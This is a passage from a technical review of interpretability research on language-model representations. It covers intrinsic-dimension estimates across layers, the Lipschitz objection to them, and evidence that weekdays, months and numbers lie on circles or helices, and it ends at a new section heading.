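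For 25,299 proteins, the estimates peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They peaked within the first third of the layers, dropped to between 5 and 7 for much of the network, and rose again towards the output. The low values were nearly the same in all three models, although the models' widths range from 480 to 2,560. For 90,000 images, the estimates peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. They then dipped to about 22 at roughly 40% of the depth, and in the two larger models they rose to a second, lower peak.

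Before training, Image GPT's intrinsic dimension was about the same in every layer. In both Image GPT and ESM-2, the first peak appeared early in training, and the dip in the layers after it formed later. The shape of the profile therefore depends on what the network has learned.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) carried out the corresponding study on text. They used five models of about 7 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 distinct 20-token sequences from each of three collections, namely novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources). They split each set of sequences into five groups of 10,000 and applied Gride to each group. They used the last token's activation because attention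 in these models passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sequence.

The estimates were on the order of ten. In four of the five models, the main peak in dimension started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had another peak near the output, but only in OLMo was it as high as the first. The researchers re-tested two of the models with sequences of 128 tokens and got very similar results.

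They also shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, which preserved the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. On this shuffled text the estimates stayed low in every layer. Versions of Pythia saved later in training had higher estimates and a sharper peak. The estimator was the same for real and shuffled text, so it alone probably doesn't explain the profile.

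The meaning of the peak is less clear. Cheng and colleagues see it as the stage at which the model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. Around the peak, probes become worse at recovering sentence length, while probes for swapped words and out-of-place meanings come close to their best accuracy. Next-token prediction also tended to be better when the peak came earlier (rank correlation of 0.65 between peak onset and prediction error). That correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and text collection, but only five models.

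Valeriani and colleagues, by contrast, found the most meaningful representations in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of this disagreement, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and tested for meaning by comparing the labels of neighbouring points. We can't tell from a high estimate alone whether a layer represents meaning well.

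### Newer measurements

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* obtained its TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 from the activations at every token position in Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 vectors per layer. Many of those vectors came from the same passage and so shared much of their context. On the same activations, the Levina-Bickel maximum-likelihood method gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8, 20 to 39% higher than TwoNN depending on the model. By the final layer, the maximum-likelihood estimates had fallen to between 11.2 and 17.4.

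The paper treats the narrow range of peaks as a sign of consistency across models. Part of this agreement could come from the estimator, because it underestimates more as the true dimension grows. This brings high estimates closer together, so the models may differ more than the range of 19 to 22 suggests.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers 28 models and uses multiple-choice questions instead of ordinary passages. It estimates dimension at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to choose an answer. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, in models of width 768 to 4,096. Across layers, the estimates for MLP outputs rose and then fell in a clear hump, while those for the residual stream changed more smoothly, often in only one direction. The profile therefore also depends on where in each layer the researcher takes the vector. The hump appeared only on tasks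 where the model's accuracy rose well above the baseline, a link that the paper calls correlational.

These prompts share a template and all ask for a letter, so they vary less than unrelated texts but much more than sentences in which only the weekday changes. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the estimated dimension in the last layer.

| Study | Models | Token read | Points per layer | Estimator | Estimates |
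|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | 3 protein models | Average over all | 25,299 | TwoNN | Peaks of 20 to 32 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | 3 image models | Average over all | 90,000 | TwoNN | Peaks of 25 to 32 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 language models | Last | 10,000 | Gride | Order of 10 |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | 6 language models | Every token | About 1,800 | TwoNN | Peaks of 19 to 22 |
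| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 language models | Last | One per question | TwoNN, Gride and maximum likelihood | Mostly 5 to 37 |

### How the final word changes the estimate

In a large sample of ordinary text, many sequences end in the same word, and this repetition can affect the estimated dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares activations at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had higher estimates in nearly all of the model's 36 layers, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

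The main experiment used four-sentence Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and recorded the activation at that noun. It used eleven sets of 10,000 activations. One set contained a single noun in 10,000 contexts, another contained 10,000 nouns in one context each, and the rest lay in between. The experiment applied Gride at six scales, where scale $k$ compares the distance to the $k$-th neighbour with the distance to the $(k/2)$-th.

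Suppose each noun has $m$ activations and these form a tight cluster. The nearest $m-1$ neighbours of any activation then belong to the same noun. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, Gride measures only how the representation of one noun varies with context, which the researchers call the local regime. If $k/2$ is at least $m$, both neighbours belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged. This is the global regime. The change from one to the other begins at $k = m$, which for a sample of $N$ activations means

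$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

different nouns. With 10,000 activations, that is 625 nouns at scale 16 and about 20 at scale 512. When the researchers plotted the estimates against $k/m$, the results from all six scales fell on nearly the same curve in each of four layers, without any fitted parameters.

Sets with more nouns gave lower estimates in the local regime, perhaps because each noun had fewer contexts. In the global regime, adding nouns raised the estimates until they levelled off.

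The clustering by word on which this argument depends was almost perfect in the early and middle layers. It weakened in the last layers, where only 20 to 40% of the neighbours examined in the most varied sets shared the same word. An estimate that uses a fixed number of neighbours may therefore describe the contexts of one word in an early layer and a mixture of words in a late one.

Both regimes can also occur within one layer of an ordinary text sample. If a common word ends 5% of 10,000 sequences, it has 500 activations, far more than the 64 or so neighbours that Cheng and colleagues typically used, so an activation's neighbours can all come from the same word. A word that ends only one sequence has only other words as neighbours. The estimate combines the two regimes. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each word the same, though, so variety in the final word is unlikely to explain why shuffled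 text gave lower estimates.

### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer object to reading these profiles as dimensions. They ran Gride on the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B. They also found that the estimates rose in the early layers, but they argue that the true dimension cannot have risen.

1. TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood method all aim at the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. The pointwise dimension is

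$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

   This is the exponent in the neighbour-counting rule, taken at vanishing distance.

2. A map $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ satisfies $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \leq L\,\|x-y\|$ for all pairs of points. In other words, it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of $L$.

3. Such a map sends every point within distance $\rho$ of $x$ to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The share of the new data within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$ is therefore at least as large as the share of the old data within $\rho$ of $x$.

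4. Take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative for small distances and so reverses the inequality. The new ratio is at most $\log\mu(B(x,\rho))/(\log\rho + \log L)$. As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log\rho$ falls without limit while $\log L$ stays fixed, so $L$ drops out. The new dimension cannot exceed the old one.

5. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of them. A network made of these parts cannot raise the pointwise dimension from one layer to the next.

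This is why Schulte and Rügamer dispute that the bias is similar across layers. If it were, the estimates would rise and fall with the true dimension. If they instead rise where the true dimension stays level or falls, even the shape of the profile is misleading. The argument still holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because it applies to each one. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, the estimates rose even for images from a single category.

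A second result, which applies only to language models, is that the pointwise dimension is exactly zero at every layer. The possible token sequences form a list, as noted earlier, so any probability distribution over them gives each activation that occurs some fixed positive probability $c$. A ball of any radius $r$ around such an activation contains at least that share of the data. As $r$ shrinks to zero, $\log c$ stays fixed and $\log r$ falls without limit, so the ratio in step 1 goes to zero.

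By this standard, an estimate of 20 for ordinary text and an estimate of one for a set of weekday activations would both be wrong. The zero result also makes the Lipschitz theorem of little use in language models, since its inequality becomes $0 \leq 0$.

Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer don't assign them dimension zero. They treat a stored image as an approximation to continuous light, whereas there is no continuum between one word and the next. The choice between zero and a positive dimension therefore depends partly on what one takes the stored data to represent.

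### What might drive the profile instead

Because the profile was consistent across models, Schulte and Rügamer believed it reflects something real about the representations. They first looked at the distances the estimators use. In the early layers, the average distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one and raised the estimates. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

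Adding a constant to all distances can greatly raise the TwoNN estimate. Suppose a typical point has its first neighbour at distance 1 and its second at 1.1. If 1.1 is the median ratio, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of about 7. Multiplying both distances by ten leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged, but adding nine to both gives 10 and 10.1, a ratio of 1.01, which raises the estimate to about 70.

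The model's width was 4,096 at every layer, so it can't explain the profile. The average angle between activations from different prompts also hardly changed with depth, but the length of the activation vectors grew in much the same way as the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model keeps adding information about each prompt's context, which moves the prompts apart.

Growth in vector length does not fully explain the changes in estimated dimension. Lengthening every vector by the same factor would leave all distance ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image classifiers the researchers examined, vectors tended to get shorter with depth, but the estimates still rose and fell.

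They therefore measured how the variance is spread over directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal direction $i$ and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is its share of the total, the entropy of the eigenvalues is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

When $D$ directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the entropy is $\log D$ and the participation ratio is $D$. The entropy profile closely resembled the Gride profile in all three language models: both rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer found similar matches in image models.

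On this reading, a rising profile mostly reflects variance spreading over more directions, which is a change in linear dimension. The evidence is that the curves look similar, and nobody in the study changed the entropy directly to see whether the estimates changed with it. Linear and intrinsic dimension can also differ. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the representations of character counts lie along a one-dimensional curve, but their variance is spread over six directions.

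### Does the theorem apply to last-token activations?

Standard attention doesn't quite meet the condition in step 2 because it multiplies activations by one another, so the factor by which it stretches distances can grow without limit as the activations get larger. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the theorem to bounded inputs, for which attention is Lipschitz. That restriction is reasonable here because all five models in the study by Cheng and colleagues normalise activations before attention, which limits their size.

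Some models also contain hard choices, such as sending a token to only a few of many subnetworks. These choices cause jumps in the map, so it isn't Lipschitz overall. But the dimension still can't rise if the choices divide the input space into finitely many regions and the map is Lipschitz within each one.

A more serious problem is that the theorem compares a set of points with its image under one map. No such map exists from the last-token activations at one layer to those at the next, because attention also uses the activations of all the earlier tokens.

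Prompts of equal length that all end in "Monday" have identical last-token activations before the first layer, so these activations form a single point. After the first layer they differ, because attention has added information from different contexts. If those contexts could vary continuously, the last-token dimension would rise from zero to a positive value without violating the theorem.

The theorem does apply to the activations of all tokens taken together. For a 20-token sequence in a model of width 4,096, that is a vector of 81,920 numbers. The dimension of the set of these vectors can't rise from one layer to the next, and the dimension of the last-token set can't exceed it. Below that limit, the last-token dimension can grow as attention brings in more of the context. The same holds for the token averages that Valeriani and colleagues used, because the average at one layer doesn't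 determine the average at the next. The theorem is a stronger objection to profiles from image classifiers, where each point contains everything that the next layer receives.

This gap does not affect the zero-dimension result. That result concerns the limit as the distance shrinks to zero, so no finite sample can contradict it. Whether such a limit is the right thing to ask about remains an open question.

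Cheng and colleagues had already written that the dimension depends on the scale in almost every real system. For each combination of model and text collection, they tried various neighbourhood sizes and chose one, often around 32, from a range over which the estimate was roughly stable. Halving or doubling the chosen size changed the estimates very little.

The dimension measured at a finite scale can also rise because a layer amplifies variation that was negligible in the layer before. For example, a flat circular ribbon with a radius of one and a width of 0.001 has a true dimension of two, but a nearest-neighbour estimator will give a value close to one if neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width a thousandfold, turning it into a broad ring, the estimate rises to about two. The layer is Lipschitz and the true dimension is two throughout, but the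 higher estimate still reflects a real change in the ribbon's shape.

This defence works only if the scale is stated as part of the claim. Using the same neighbour rank in every layer doesn't keep the distance the same, because distances grow with depth. The neighbours may also change from other uses of the same word to uses of different words. When the estimated dimension is near 20, even the closest neighbours are far apart relative to the spread of the whole set. The profile is a reproducible statistic that changes with training and word order, but it is weak evidence that a layer's activations lie on a smooth 20-dimensional manifold.

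### From ordinary text to a single concept

A whole-text estimate of 20 is compatible with the weekdays lying on a one-dimensional curve, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the estimate would be the same if the weekdays were scattered in no order.

The Lipschitz theorem can make the dimension estimate for a single concept trivial. Suppose a researcher replaces the input vector for the weekday with a mixture of the vectors for Monday and Tuesday, and gradually changes the proportions while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The entire input then depends on one number, so by the theorem the activations at every layer form a set of dimension at most one, whatever the model has learned. Finding an intrinsic dimension of one would therefore not be evidence about how the model represents weekdays. The shape of the path could still be informative. For example, the researcher could check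 whether the paths between all seven pairs of neighbouring days join into a round loop.

Neither of Schulte and Rügamer's results undermines claims about linear dimension. PCA can measure how close seven centroids lie to a plane, whatever their intrinsic dimension. A Lipschitz map can raise linear dimension, for instance by bending a line segment into an arc, so the number of directions can change from layer to layer without contradicting either result.

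The word-count effect is the more practical concern when applying Gride to single activations of weekdays and months. With 10,000 weekday activations and 10,000 month activations, each day has about 1,430 and each month about 830. At scale 1,024, the estimate for weekdays would describe variation within one day, while the estimate for months would also include variation between months. At scale 512 or below, both estimates would describe variation within a single day or month. If these words behave like the nouns that Osman and colleagues tested, weekdays would then tend to get the higher estimate just because each day has more contexts. A fair comparison would need the same number of values and the same number of prompts for each value.

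## What is the evidence that weekdays and months form circles?

By 2023, researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. Adam Yedidia had shown that the vectors GPT-2 learns for token positions form a helix. Engels and colleagues then asked whether models trained on ordinary text store concepts this way. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features without choosing concepts in advance, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

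### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on points spaced evenly around a circle to see how they would represent it using only single directions. With a dictionary of two directions, the autoencoder used both for every point and added a fixed offset. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active at any point. The training penalty on active directions favours the second solution, so a large dictionary should represent a circle with a group of entries that point in similar directions.

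The search for such groups went as follows:

1. Take a trained sparse autoencoder. For the smallest GPT-2, the researchers used a dictionary of about 25,000 directions that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own on over a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions at layer 8.
2. Group the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, a standard clustering method produced 1,000 groups. In Mistral, the researchers linked each direction to its two most similar ones, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.
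3. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the directions in one cluster only. Skip activations in which none of them is active.
4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and plot them two components at a time.
5. Look for shapes in the plots, or score each plane automatically.

Step 3 removes most of what else varies in ordinary text, such as topic, grammar and position.

The researchers tested the procedure on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, and the clusters matched the two planes exactly. The test was easy because each point lay on only one circle and they asked for exactly two clusters.

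### Can the plane be split into simpler parts?

A round cloud of points could still combine two unrelated quantities. In symbols, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

or makes the distribution a mixture of two groups that don't overlap,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1. The term $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero throughout the first group, so this group has fewer dimensions than the whole. In practice, two graded scores take the place of these exact conditions.

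The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = E\!\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

$E$ is the average over all points. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other and is zero if they are independent. Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles for each plane and estimated the probabilities on a 40-by-40 grid. On a circle, each horizontal coordinate has at most two possible vertical coordinates, so the index is high at every angle.

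The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a point in the plane, $v$ and $c$ set the direction and position of the line, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If two features never occur together and each has its own line, one of the lines contains at least half of the points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the formula gives about 22%, with the band lying along one edge. Twelve equally spaced corners give 25% and seven give 29%. The gaps between weekdays therefore raise the index a little, but not enough to make the week look like a mixture of separate features.

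Neither score uses the labels, so a heptagon with the days in scrambled order would score exactly the same as one in calendar order. The scores can support the claim that a plane forms a unit, but evidence that the points follow the calendar has to come from their order.

### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by eye, using the first four principal components of each. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century stood out. In each of these three, the points lay in order around a ring.

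The researchers then scored all 1,000 clusters automatically. They averaged each index over the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and ranked the clusters by $S \times (1-M_\epsilon)$. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They also ranked the clusters by the worse of their positions on the two indices. In that ranking, weekdays came 8th, months 105th and years 12th.

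In a random ranking, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900. But the researchers had picked these three because they looked circular, so the ranks mainly show that the scores respond to circles. A high score doesn't guarantee a meaningful shape. Clusters for the tokens "such" and "B" also ranked near the top, and Engels and colleagues say they may be failing to interpret some high-scoring features.

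Visual inspection of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B again found circles for days and months, but no other clear case. The plots also contained other words, with the token "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. This is only modest support, because "weekend" had a one-in-seven chance of falling in the right gap between days.

The clearest circle was usually in components 2 and 3. Component 1 corresponded to intensity, or how strongly the cluster was active, which appears in the plots as the radius of the ring. Plotting components 2 and 3 gives a view along the axis of the cone mentioned earlier, so the plot can show a neat ring even though the rebuilt activations vary most along that axis.

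Intensity matters less when every prompt names a weekday in the same role. Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. They applied PCA to the full activations at the day or month token, without a sparse autoencoder. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, circles appeared in the top two components at many layers, but not all. Much of the other visible structure came from the number of days or months to add, which appears earlier in the prompt.

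They also projected the Mistral activations for these weekday prompts onto the plane they had found by clustering, and the points again formed a circle. The plane therefore isn't specific to the text used in the search. This result doesn't help determine whether the order of the days arose by chance, because days that form tight clumps would usually keep any order, even a scrambled one, on new prompts. Replacing points on these circles during a run also changes the models' answers, which is separate evidence about the circles' function.

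Two later studies found the same order in Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts of the form "It's {time} on {day}" and found a weekday circle at layer 19. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. The centroids, which represent the answer rather than the day or month in the question, lay in calendar order around a loop.

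Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve through the centroids, but the curve adds no evidence of a circle beyond the centroids' positions.

### How likely is calendar order by chance?

If every pair of days were equally far apart, the seven centroids would vary equally in all six dimensions they span, so any two perpendicular directions in that space would account for a third of the variance. For twelve equally distant months, the share would be two elevenths, or 18%.

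The evidence that weekdays form a circle is that PCA, without using the labels, finds a plane where they lie in a circle in calendar order. The existence of such a plane means little by itself, because even seven equally distant days have one. Projecting them onto a suitable plane gives a regular heptagon in calendar order, and other planes give regular heptagons in every other order. Each of these planes contains exactly a third of the variance, so PCA would not favor the calendar order.

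A share somewhat above a third isn't remarkable either. PCA chooses the directions along which the given points vary most, so even random points exceed a third. Seven points scattered evenly in 4,096 dimensions would have about 35% of their variance in the top two components. If their scatter were confined to 20 dimensions, the share would be about 55%. A plot of the top two components can look round in all these cases, so it helps to report their share of the variance next to the plot.

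The order of the points is a stricter test. Since $n$ points can go around a loop in $(n-1)!/2$ orders, a random order would match the calendar with a chance of one in 360 for days, as mentioned earlier, and one in 19,958,400 for months. These chances apply to a single plane chosen in advance.

Engels and colleagues looked at many planes, though. Four components form six pairs, so 500 clusters give 3,000 planes. The table shows how the chances of seeing the order change if each plane is an independent trial.

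| | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Most dimensions the centroids can span | 6 | 11 |
| Variance in any two directions if all points are equally distant | 33% | 18% |
| Possible orders around a loop | 360 | 19,958,400 |
| Chance of calendar order in one plane | 1 in 360 | 1 in 19,958,400 |
| In at least one of 6 planes | 1 in 60 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| In at least one of 3,000 planes | Nearly certain | 1 in 6,700 |

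The last row greatly overstates how easily luck could put the weekdays in order, because most clusters don't respond to weekdays and can't show the seven days in any order. If one cluster per model contains the weekdays, six planes is a fairer count. Calendar order would then appear by luck in both GPT-2 and Mistral about once in 3,600 tries. For months, the result would be unlikely to be luck even if all 3,000 planes were counted.

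Assuming that every order is equally likely also overstates the evidence for a circle. A model might place Saturday next to Sunday just because both are free days. Of the 360 possible orders, 120 have these two side by side, so if we take that placement as given, the calendar order has a one in 120 chance of appearing in a single plane. The test is weaker for shorter cycles. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so finding them in the right one would prove very little.

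Ruling out chance doesn't explain why neighbouring days are close together or show whether their loop is round. A sequence with two ends can also produce a ring-like plot, as the years of the twentieth century do, even though 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900.

### Comparing the circle with other shapes

A stricter way to test for a circle is to see whether another shape fits better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for such comparisons. For calendar dates it works like this:

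1. Give each prompt a label $y$ from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December.
2. Choose a candidate shape and compute how far apart any two labels would be on it. With $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$, the distance is $\delta$ on a straight line and $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ on a semicircle. On a circle it is $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, so late December is close to early January.
3. Use classical multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates, to build the ideal shape in three dimensions.
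4. Fit a linear map $W$ from the activations to those coordinates.
5. Apply the map to activations left out of the fitting, and measure how far the distances between them are from the ideal ones $d_{ij}$.

The last step uses a score called stress:

$$\text{Stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues report its negative logarithm, so higher numbers are better in their results.

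Each of their prompts describes three people who do the same thing on different dates or at different times, and ends with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The table gives the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured at the end of the prompt.

| Candidate shape | Dates: who was first? | Dates: who fits the season? | Times: who was last? | Times: who fits the part of the day? |
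|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 0.72 | 6.45 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 0.96 | 6.79 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 6.52 | **1.21** | 6.94 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | **6.85** | 0.89 | **6.98** |

For dates, the circle scored best in all seven models for which the researchers repeated the comparison on 500 resampled data sets. It also scored best for times of day. When the question asked for a season or a part of the day instead, separate clusters fitted best, even though the prompts contained the same kinds of dates and times. None of the tasks used weekday names, so these results are evidence about the calendar year and times of day but not about weekdays.

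The scores would favour the circle even if the distances between dates contained no calendar information. If all dates were the same distance apart, the best choice of that distance would give a score of 1.66 for the circle, 1.27 for the semicircle and 1.10 for the line, for dates spread evenly over the year. Distances between points on a circle vary less, relative to their average, than those on a semicircle or line, so a single value approximates them better.

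The circle thus has a built-in advantage of about 0.4 over the semicircle, but its score for dates was only 0.12 better in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 0.23 better in the small Gemma model. Resampling shows that these margins are stable, but it can't remove the built-in advantage. From these scores alone, it's hard to tell whether the dates form a closed circle or an open arc.

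The same calculation explains the odd result for times of day. The circle had the best score of the candidate shapes, 1.21, but this was below the 1.66 that equal distances would give. A shape can therefore rank first in such a comparison without being present. Tiblias and colleagues also conclude that there is no organised structure at the end of this prompt, although they found a clear circle at the token that gives the time. They suggest that the two times in the prompt interfere with each other.

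The comparison has other limits. Separate clusters could not have scored best on dates, because at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions. A linear map can fit almost any arrangement of only seven weekdays or four seasons, so the line, semicircle and circle also scored above 6 on seasons.

When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, the circular score for dates fell to between 0.81 and 1.00 in the three main models, so the method doesn't simply fit a circle to noise. However, shuffling also gives unrelated labels to dates within the same month. A test of calendar order would keep each month's dates together and rearrange the twelve months around the circle.

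### Why similar directions can miss a circle

Engels and colleagues found few circles, and they were unsure whether the models contain few or their clustering missed some. Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to suspect that it missed some. The directions that together represent a concept may not be similar to each other, depending on how the sparse autoencoder divides the concept's shape among them, so clustering that groups similar directions can miss the concept.

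In one arrangement, which they call capture, a small fixed group of directions rebuilds every point of the shape. The formal condition is that a group $G$, no larger than the shape's linear dimension, satisfies

$$\left\|x - \sum_{i\in G} z_i(x)\,D_i\right\| \leq \varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on the shape, where $D_i$ is a direction and $z_i(x)$ is its strength at that point. For a circle, two directions are enough. The toy autoencoder with a dictionary of two is an example.

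In tiling, different directions cover different parts of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering when the parts hardly overlap, with perhaps one direction for Monday and another for Tuesday. They call it dilution when many directions overlap but no small group covers the whole shape.

Clustering by similarity can fail in either arrangement. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal decoder captures a shape of linear dimension $k$ if such a group exists, reconstruction is good, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is $1/3$. The Mistral search deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, so it would have separated the two directions of any circle that meets this condition.

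Under tiling, whether the search finds a circle depends on the number of directions. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours, which is enough to link the whole week into one cluster, even though directions three days apart have a similarity of −0.90. Four evenly spaced directions would be perpendicular to their neighbours, so the search would miss them. The method can therefore find a circle, as it did for days and months, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no circle exists.

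To see which case applies in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they selected directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of directions the shape's linear dimension would require. They conclude that these autoencoders are in the dilution regime. For weekdays, individual directions were most active near particular days, and the boundaries between their regions differed with the type of autoencoder.

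This fragmentation comes from the autoencoder and may not exist in the model. Individual directions matched poorly between autoencoders, but when the researchers compared only activations from one concept, its values were arranged very similarly across autoencoders.

They therefore propose grouping directions by when they are active instead of where they point. Simple counts of joint activity are misleading, because a direction that is active on nearly all text will seem related to everything. They fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. Each direction $i$ gets a value $s_i$ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the model assigns each pattern of activity a probability $p(s)$ with

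$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each direction is active on its own. The couplings $J_{ij}$ describe the remaining direct relation between two directions. Capture produces positive couplings, since the same directions are active together at every point. Shattering produces negative ones, since a direction for Monday is rarely active with one for Thursday. Dilution produces a mixture. The search then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

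Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how related two directions are, using the three best directions for each concept (days, colours and temperature). The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that the other is, separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test covers only nine directions, which the researchers chose using the labels, so it shows that cosine similarity can fail but not how often.

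Their search used no labels and found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Weekdays aren't among the groups they list. The researchers call this kind of search a workaround, because a direction that is involved in several concepts blurs the pattern of joint activity.

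## What shape do numbers, counts and other quantities take?

Weekdays and months repeat, so a loop suits them. Whole numbers keep increasing, but some of their properties repeat. Every second number is even, and the last digit cycles through the same ten values. In several models, the activations for numbers seem to combine a line with a set of circles. Counts and positions form other curves, and in at least one case the shape may be a surface.

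### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99, each of which all three models tokenize as a single token. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and took the activations after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period, showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component of the activations also increased almost linearly with the number.

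They put the two findings together in one formula for the activation $h_a$ of a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

The matrix $C$ maps these terms into the activation space. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix. With four periods, the curve turns at four rates at once, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix.

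The formula has nine terms, one for the line and two for each period. The sine of period 2 is $\sin(\pi a)$, which is zero for every whole number, so eight terms remain and the linear dimension is at most eight. The intrinsic dimension is one, because $a$ alone fixes all the terms. A nearest-neighbour estimator would have trouble finding that one dimension, because the distances between GPT-J's number activations have a marked period of ten. For example, 44 may lie closer to 54 than to some numbers in between.

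The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, although later tests showed that the model uses this period. They chose period 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because our number system is decimal. The formula covers only numbers below 100. The first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space.

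### Does the model use the helix?

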